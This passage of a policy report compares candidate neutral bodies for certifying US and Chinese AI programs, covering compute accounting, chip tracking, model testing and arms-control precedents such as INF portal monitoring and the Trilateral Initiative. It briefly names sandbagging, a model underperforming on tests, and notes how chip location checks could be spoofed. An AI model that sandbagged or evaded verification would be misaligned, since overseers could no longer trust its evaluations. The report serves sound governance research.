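# Who could certify US and Chinese AI programs? Candidate neutral intermediaries compared

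## What would a neutral certifier of AI programs have to do?

A neutral certifier of AI programs would examine advanced AI work in the United States or China and tell the other country whether an agreed claim about that work is true. It would belong to neither country. No such body exists as of December 2026. Candidates include a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites; neutral states such as Switzerland and Singapore; the AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and flaws; the United Nations and other intergovernmental organisations; and private auditing firms. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees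 of AI companies asked for the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

A neutral certifier would be checking work on frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, uses that term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones at many tasks. A developer produces such a model in a training run, which lasts weeks or months. During the run, thousands of specialised chips adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The chips sit in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications,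 and call the chips' working capacity compute. After training, the same chips can run the model for users, which is called inference.

Most proposals for checking AI programs start with compute, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. Chips are physical and countable, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

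### Why a state might invite an outsider in

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one major power approached dominance in AI, other major powers would act to disable the threatening project. It lists their options in rising order of violence: spying on developers' communications, covertly tampering with training runs, openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and firing missiles. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In such a standoff, a government has a motive to show that its data centres do ordinary work, and its rival has a motive to check before acting. The threat of attack also gives the rival leverage to demand inspections.

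Researchers disagree about how likely such attacks are, and Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of a very wide range of views. There is less doubt that an enemy can hit a data centre. In March 2026 Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran confirmed that it had aimed at Amazon's cloud infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, counted the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Iran was striking other targets in the Emirates at the time, so the episode is weak evidence that a state would start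 a conflict over a training run.

A certifier would not have to remove every fear a rival has. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the leading state is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy others. A modest gain in confidence may be enough to keep a rival with such doubts from attacking. The guarantee can also be narrow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features for AI chips, describes targeted guarantees that would remove other states' reason to strike first while leaving the state that develops the AI most of its benefits. However, even a certifier that can report what a program has done cannot vouch for what a government will later do with the result.

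In party-on-party inspection, each state's officials inspect the other's program, so the inspectors work for a government that might want to copy or attack it. A neutral intermediary, meaning a certifier that both sides accept as not working for the other, could see the same things and pass on only the verdict. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats a trusted third party of this kind as the ideal solution, then proposes building the function into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers hardware appealing specifically when the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust.

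Both states would keep watching each other in the meantime. Satellites, sensors and spies, which arms controllers call national technical means, show a rival's chip and power investments in broad outline. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that they give no reliable detail about what the chips compute. The inspected state has to cooperate to provide that detail.

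### Five claims, from easy to hard

How much cooperation it takes depends on the claim.

The simplest claim to certify is that a site holds a certain number of chips. Inspectors count the chips, compare the total with purchase records and leave cameras to show that none are moved elsewhere. They need access to the data halls but not to code or model weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start this at once. In theory, a chip's location could also be checked remotely. The chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay in its reply would limit how far away it could be. The method's weak point is that anyone who extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies can fake its location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*,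 examine checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, and list accredited third-party auditors among those who could carry them out.

To certify that a training run stayed under an agreed size, the certifier has to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping for this, in which the operator keeps a register of every job and the chip-hours it used. The certifier tests the register, for instance by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, or by comparing entries with power and network measurements. If the register passes, the certifier then checks whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. This requires much deeper access than a count does, because the certifier must see job logs, meters, cabling and, for the reruns, some code and data.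 Hosts would insist on managed access, which is inspection under rules that let them hide whatever is irrelevant to the claim. They might also want an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result.

Estimates of how ready these methods are differ widely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* holds that read-only access to a laboratory's logs and internal messages, with inspectors on site to question staff, would already reveal most of what matters. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, which would include installing special-purpose equipment and building a data centre that both sides have checked. They also plan for militaries and intelligence agencies using the same kind of hardware for secret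 work. A US-Chinese certifier would be safer making the same assumption, and it is hard to imagine those agencies granting blanket access to their internal messages.

A third claim is that the developer tested a model before deploying it. Such testing has support in China, where Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that developers should evaluate a model before release for its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. The certifier would need the test plan, the results and some proof that the tested model was the one deployed. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so that the tester never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. In 2024, they doubted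 that existing chips could keep out a determined state.

It is much harder to certify that safeguards work, for example that a model will refuse to help plan a cyberattack. A test record shows effort but doesn't prove that the safeguards work, so the certifier has to try to break them itself, with skilled staff, plenty of time and close access to the model and its design. Even then, a pass means only that these testers failed to break them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, among the open problems of evaluation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques inadequate for proving a model's inner workings to another party, so looking inside the model does not settle the question either. The certificate also goes out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a new review at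 each major version and a new test after each repair.

The hardest claim to certify is that no secret program exists, because it concerns places the host has not declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists assurance about secret clusters and training runs among the things that would calm an adversary, so a fearful government may want this assurance most. But the evidence for it is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which had located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which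 still leaves room for a hidden stock.

To narrow the gap, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds protection for whistleblowers, because a rival's spies may learn nothing about work inside a military facility. A certifier would need supply-chain records, private interviews with staff, and the right to visit any suspected site at short notice (a "challenge inspection"), which few states grant readily.

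### An example task

This report compares the candidates on one hypothetical task, with illustrative numbers. A state has declared a site with 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. An agreement forbids any undeclared training run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and the certifier must state each quarter whether one took place at the site.

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

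10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day ≈ 29 days

The site could therefore complete three forbidden runs in a 91-day quarter. A cheat could also complete one run without interrupting the site's normal business, by using about 32,000 of the chips for the whole quarter. By Scher and Thiergart's accounting, the site has 218 million chip-hours a quarter and the run needs 69 million of them, so the certifier has to account for at least 68% of all chip-hours to rule the run out. If the cheat uses the chips more efficiently, at 50%, that share rises to 75%.

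*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a similar case, in which the United States and China declare large runs in advance and a jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories. Daley warns that a regime which detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied gives "information, not a warning". The quarterly report is open to that objection because a run that starts on the first day of the quarter ends on day 29, two months before the report arrives.

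Whether the reporting delay is tolerable depends on how fast the other side must react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading and a following power. Under the paper's assumed numbers, the pause holds only while the leader has at least about 6.9 months to answer a secret advance by the follower. The time available is set by how long the follower would need to catch up, and it shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Waiting three months for a report would use up more than two fifths of the 6.9-month minimum. Quarterly reporting is therefore about the least frequent that a worried government could accept, and a body able to monitor continuously would leave it more time to respond.

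The certificate would also cover only the declared site. A hidden site with 10,000 chips of the same speed could finish the run in about 290 days, and ten such sites working together could finish it in about 29. A site of that size is near the limit of what satellites reliably find.

How sure the certifier has to be is a political judgement that no calculation can settle. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, the United States asked for seven, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

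### Four tests for every candidate

Each candidate faces the same four tests. They ask for evidence that an outsider can look up.

| Test | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Has the body done comparable technical work? | Past inspections, audits or model tests; staff who can check chip records |
| Perceived neutrality | Who funds, staffs and hosts it, and what has each capital said of it? | Budget shares, nationality of staff, location, official statements |
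| Security against espionage | What has leaked from it? | Known breaches and spy cases, vetting of staff, handling of data |
| Legal authority | What legal act gets it through the door? | A treaty, a national law, a contract or the host's consent |

A good result on one test does not make up for failure on another. For example, brilliant engineers cannot certify a program if no law or contract lets them into the building, and a body with a perfect treaty mandate is useless if its files reach a foreign intelligence service.

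A certifier is neutral only if the governments concerned judge it to be. Washington and Beijing each decide for themselves whether a body works for the other side, and they may decide differently about the same body. They consider its charter, location, funding, staff nationalities and handling of its last dispute. Daley observes that if the parties distrust a panel, how it keeps their information or how it describes results, shared assurance becomes impossible, however good the technical work. A certifier can also lose its standing after years of acceptance because of a new director, a new donor or a leak. It may be most at risk when it issues its first adverse finding, because the accused government has every reason to call it biased.

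## What have Washington and Beijing said they would accept?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans involved in major military action. None of these commitments includes an inspection, a certifier or a role for any third party. Each government's view of a certifier can therefore only be inferred from what its officials have said about regulation, the other side and their terms for talks.

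### The three summits of 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official AI dialogue, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, according to a history from Fudan University in Shanghai. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's (2026) Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments held no more formal talks on AI risks between the Geneva meeting and Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy.

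MacCarthy and Schonander date the change of mood to 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released publicly. Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable abilities, and that such a model could cause catastrophe no matter where it was built.

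At the May summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May and added that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on developing and governing the technology (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI policy towards China, described a narrower goal of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks within four to eight weeks.

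After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that he also called for "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. This is the closest a senior American official came in 2026 to the language of verification, but Bessent was talking about governments informing each other, not about letting someone check.

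Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
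| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text kept the ordinary term. This disagreement does little harm in a communiqué, but it would matter more in a certifier's mandate, because a certifier needs a claim that both governments word the same way.

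The incident channel is also unfinished. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to report. In mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees an advantage in such a modest channel because two governments can use it without trusting each other first. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun but also recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Even a well-staffed channel carries only what a government chooses to send, so it can help after an accident but offers no protection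 against a rival that wants to hide a training run.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Each government would learn how the other tests models, but not whether a particular model had passed.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also, more weakly, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).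 An army could keep the weaker promise while letting AI choose targets in smaller actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). EconoTimes still listed the round as due on 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but AsiaOne's account of the interview afterwards mentions neither a session nor a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

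### What each side says about regulation

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. In September, while agreeing to the alert system, he was also reluctant to add new guardrails because they might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In June, Bessent called a Chinese lead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen, he added that staying ahead was American laboratories' best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An administration that holds this view can accept some rules, but it will first consider how each rule would affect the gap between the two countries.

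Xi has been more willing to talk about limits in general terms. During the September visit, he said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). Two days after his return, the foreign ministry called for a fair global system of AI governance with the UN at its centre, and offered to keep talking to Washington on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Asked in November about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). These statements commit China to very little, and any developer can claim to support human control. But they show a preference for forums in which Washington and its allies do not set the terms.

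Each side has also described the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead (观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026)). Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the race (Asia Times (2026)). Some of this is meant for a home audience, but it still makes concessions harder, because a government that admits an inspector may appear to confirm the other side's claim.

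### The Chinese case for reciprocity

Both governments use the word "reciprocity". The White House's 17 May *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit bases the whole relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". Cai Cuihong, who helps run a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, has described what reciprocity might require in AI. Cai's views are not government policy, but the newsletter that reports them notes that such experts help shape the Chinese debate.

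Cai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports, model evaluation methods and techniques for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). But China would not accept a passive role in assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also wants the talks to stick to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that security does not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Cai argues that governance must include developing countries, not only a few technological powers.

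The argument has some force, because whoever writes a test decides which abilities count as dangerous and what score is too high, and a government could use that power to hold back a competitor. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it catching up. Reciprocity in Cai's sense would still allow a certifier, but China would have to help write the tests and the same inspectors would have to visit American laboratories. A commentary from China Economic Net similarly urges the two countries to improve systems for assessing risk and to make joint assessments through the dialogue (中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026)).

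Other Chinese specialists propose more modest steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, shared terminology and exercises in which both sides rehearse for an AI crisis. Xiao worries that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

### How much could the talks produce?

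American analysts disagree about whether the dialogue can lead to binding limits. Without agreed limits, a certifier would have much less to certify.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a regular exchange of information between technical experts. Each side would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would adopt a safeguard in return for a concession. They take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their example. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce the policy, which each had already decided on for his own reasons. They think red lines and release restrictions might enter the talks later, once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

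MacCarthy and Schonander argue against two more ambitious proposals, which they think are unachievable in the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis-management mechanism in which the governments would set red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models.

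So far, events have mostly proved them right. The governments have agreed to the channel in Triolo's mechanism but have announced no red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander had already allowed for urgent messages between scheduled meetings. The Shenzhen understanding also resembles the nuclear statement, because the two leaders endorsed a restraint but provided no way to check it.

Distrust of Beijing can support either side of the dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low. If that is right, a deal is unlikely, but any deal would need strong verification. Parallel declarations leave less for a certifier to do, because neither country has promised the other anything.

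Some people in the AI industry want Washington to prepare for binding limits now. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The post covers two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, that build such tools and so stand to gain from government support. It lists claims the tools might prove, such as that certain chips are only running finished models, or that the model in use passed agreed tests. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats computations to check them, on a single rack of Nvidia chips. At Lucid's test site, a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

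Washington could fund this research without having to admit any inspectors, so an administration that dislikes guardrails may find the request easier to grant. The research would also give a future certifier better equipment.

### Probable objections to an outsider

Washington would probably object to any certifier whose work delayed American developers, because Trump cites the lead over China as his reason for resisting guardrails. It would probably also fear leaks. In June, the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which China denied. If American officials worry about foreigners using a model, they are likely to worry more about foreign inspectors reading a laboratory's logs, even inspectors from a neutral country such as Switzerland.

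Beijing would most likely object to the certifier's rules. Judging by its statements, it would resist a certifier that applied American tests or grew out of a group it had not joined, such as the international network of AI safety institutes, which began without China in 2024. A limit that applied equally to both countries could also seem unfair. If American companies had already completed training runs above the limit in the example task, Chinese officials might see it as a way to preserve the American lead.

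China would probably suspect espionage as well. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have recommended the AI talks partly because they offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. An inspector's count of chips at Chinese sites would reveal even more, including how well American export controls were working. Beijing might therefore accept a certifier that reported only whether a forbidden run had taken place, but refuse one that passed chip counts to Washington.

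## Do rival powers usually let neutral outsiders inspect them?

Rival powers rarely let neutral outsiders inspect them. When two states have agreed to arms inspections, they have nearly always sent their own officials. The best figures come from a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2026, two teams used the database to study 99 verification mechanisms (separate arrangements for checking compliance) from agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

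In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) in bilateral agreements. In the 38 mechanisms in multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26%, and an existing outside organisation did it in 21%. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report the same percentages in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. They count 33 treaties where Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, but both teams count 99 mechanisms.

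These figures are a weak guide to what would work between the US and China. A treaty with five types of inspection can enter the count five times, and neither team counted how many inspections took place. The bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are also all American-Soviet, so the 95% may mostly reflect how those two governments liked to work.

The pattern also has a practical explanation. Two states can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of states can't easily coordinate mutual inspections, so large treaties need a common inspectorate. The United States and China would not have that problem. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues give another reason to use a neutral secretariat, which is that governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. That reason applies equally to two states.

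The data also exclude cases where distrust prevented inspection. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties signed since 1817 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Nobody knows how many of those treaties might have included inspections if the parties had found an outsider they both trusted.

Institutions do carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data (checks that follow a suspected violation), although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. But the inference rests on only 13 cases, and most of the institutions served multilateral treaties.

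### Inspectors at each other's gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, is a good example of rivals inspecting each other. To check that production had stopped, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one missile plant in the other's country, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. In July 1988, American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah. The treaty called this portal monitoring, and it was one of five types of inspection. In roughly the first year, the Americans carried out 245 inspection missions and the Soviets 97, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

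The main difficulty at Votkinsk was telling two missiles apart. The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which the plant still assembled. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history of the American inspectors' work, explains that the missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25's 3.07. The Americans measured each railcar that could hold a missile and planned to pass it through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that showed the length and diameter of the second stage. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its canister. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant.

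The United States had no comparable pair of missiles, but it opened the Magna plant for the sake of reciprocity, the principle that Chinese experts now stress in AI talks. The plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile. It belonged to Hercules, so a private American company has already worked with a rival's inspectors at its gate. Hercules and the US inspection agency put a two-mile fence around the site, which 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The agency's head said American escorts stayed with the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' history).

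The arrangement survived a serious dispute. In early 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about CargoScan's magnetic tapes, operating procedures and X-ray safety, and did not accept that it was ready for use. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Americans kept it under observation in their compound while the two governments discussed what to do. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister for the inspectors, then took the missile away without a scan. Two more missiles left unscanned the same day. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes, and CargoScan was scanning railcars by the end of the month.

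No neutral party helped settle the matter. Each government had inspectors at the other's plant, so each stood to lose access if the arrangement collapsed. The two governments also had a joint commission in Geneva to handle such problems.

Russia and the United States could not settle a later dispute under the same treaty. Washington accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned, and Russia replied that the missile's range was short enough to be legal. The 13 years of portal monitoring had ended long before, and in December 2018 Russia refused to let American inspectors examine the missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). No third party had the power to examine it either, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia might have refused a neutral inspector too, but that refusal would have counted against it with other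 governments as well as Washington.

Votkinsk is a good model for checking that chips do not leave a data centre. It is less useful for the example task, because a forbidden training run produces nothing that inspectors could measure at the gate.

### Whole-lab inspection

In August 2026, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, proposed in AI Frontiers that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. They called this "whole-lab inspection". The inspectors could question staff, read logs and messages, and examine equipment, code and records of chip use.

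Choussat and Khoja argue that this can be done with existing technology and without an intermediary. AI companies already log their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, so they could give inspectors access to these systems. AI agents could help search the records. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, for example, inspectors would look at the jobs that use the most chips and ask what each one is for. To find secret projects, Choussat and Khoja would track chips from the factory onwards, as Scher and Thiergart would. As a precedent, they cite the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases.

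The proposal would let each country's auditors see the other's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja acknowledge this but think it would change little, because AI companies already leak them. Researchers change jobs and publish their work, and a determined state can bribe employees or break into networks.

The article's case is weakest here. An inspector with permission to read everything could collect a company's secrets more systematically than a thief, who gets only some of them, slowly and at some risk. The inspector would also learn how the company's computers are arranged and defended. That knowledge would make it easier to launch cyberattacks or poison training data, which the article names as ways to slow down a country that refuses inspection. The American inspectors at Votkinsk learned the outer dimensions of missiles, but access to a laboratory's code would be closer to having the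 blueprints.

A reader raised other objections on the forum LessWrong, where AI Frontiers' article also appeared. The reader expected national security agencies to resist giving up an advantage in an important technology, and pointed out that inspectors would have no access to a classified site. The reader also doubted that anyone could easily tell research from ordinary use of a model by watching the chips. The reply was that governments can find large stocks of chips without knowing what the chips do, and can sabotage the sites of a country that hides its work, as they have done with nuclear enrichment plants.

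Sabotage might deter cheating, but it would bring back the danger that makes inspection attractive. A country that expected its rival to attack any closed site would also have a strong reason to hide its military computing. Whole-lab inspection could still be the quickest way to check commercial laboratories if both governments decided they feared the technology more than each other. Otherwise, they would need a way to answer questions about a program without showing it to the rival.

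### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia worked with the IAEA on the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from nuclear weapons without learning the weapons' secrets. Both countries already had voluntary inspection agreements with the IAEA, but these let them take material back. The United States had submitted 12 tonnes on such terms in 1993, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project throughout. Under the planned agreements, each country would choose what to submit but could not later withdraw it.

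Secrecy was a legal duty as well as a military interest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's inspectors might have picked up design information. The three parties studied the agency's usual measurements and concluded that all of them could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, as Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, explains. They therefore reduced the inspection to three questions with yes-or-no answers, which Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists:

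- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is it weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The container would go into a large box with radiation detectors. An information barrier would hide the readings, and the inspector would see a green light for yes or a red light for no. The box would shut itself down if anyone opened it.

The negotiators also limited what the IAEA would certify. They considered having it confirm that an object was a particular model of warhead, but this raised far greater security concerns, so they settled for having it confirm that a container held weapons material. They took 1% of the monitored stock as a working figure for how much missing material would matter, and used it to decide how many containers to sample. The limit on training runs in the example task has the same purpose.

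By November 2001, the parties had nearly agreed on a model treaty. They later worked out most of the arrangements for one storage site in each country, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. The hardest remaining technical problem was finding equipment that all three parties could trust. According to Shea's 2001 report, the host country would have to manufacture the equipment and certify that it could not be used for spying. The IAEA would then have to make sure that the host had not rigged it to give a false pass. If the IAEA supplied the equipment instead, the host would test it by secret methods and might never give it back. The parties agreed to design, build and test everything together, but the project ended before they had done so. They had also not agreed on who would pay, or on when material had become permanently unusable for weapons.

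The project then ended for political reasons. In 2000, the United States and Russia signed a separate agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each. They negotiated it between themselves and told the IAEA when the talks were almost over. Shea believes this agreement drew attention away from the initiative. The new Bush administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included support for the project, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In 2002, the two governments declared the study complete and left each country to make its own agreement with the IAEA. Shea says the new leaders chose to "call it a success, and walk away". Neither country opened negotiations with the IAEA, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre.

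Shea thinks the initiative was legally ready in 2002, with some details left to negotiate, while Mayhew thinks political support ran out before the legal and technical work was complete. The unfinished work on the box supports Mayhew. American and Russian weapons scientists kept improving it after 2002 and by 2010 had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to confirm that it gave true results.

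The initiative is good evidence that two nuclear rivals and a neutral can design an inspection that protects secrets. We learn much less from it about how a neutral would catch cheating, because each state would have chosen which material to submit. A certifier in the example task would have to rule out something the host had not declared.

### The commission in Korea

In Korea, neutral inspectors did start work, but their inspections lasted less than three years. The armistice of July 1953 barred both sides from strengthening their forces, though they could replace troops and worn-out weapons. It set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) notes that a country counted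 as neutral if its forces had not fought in the war, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

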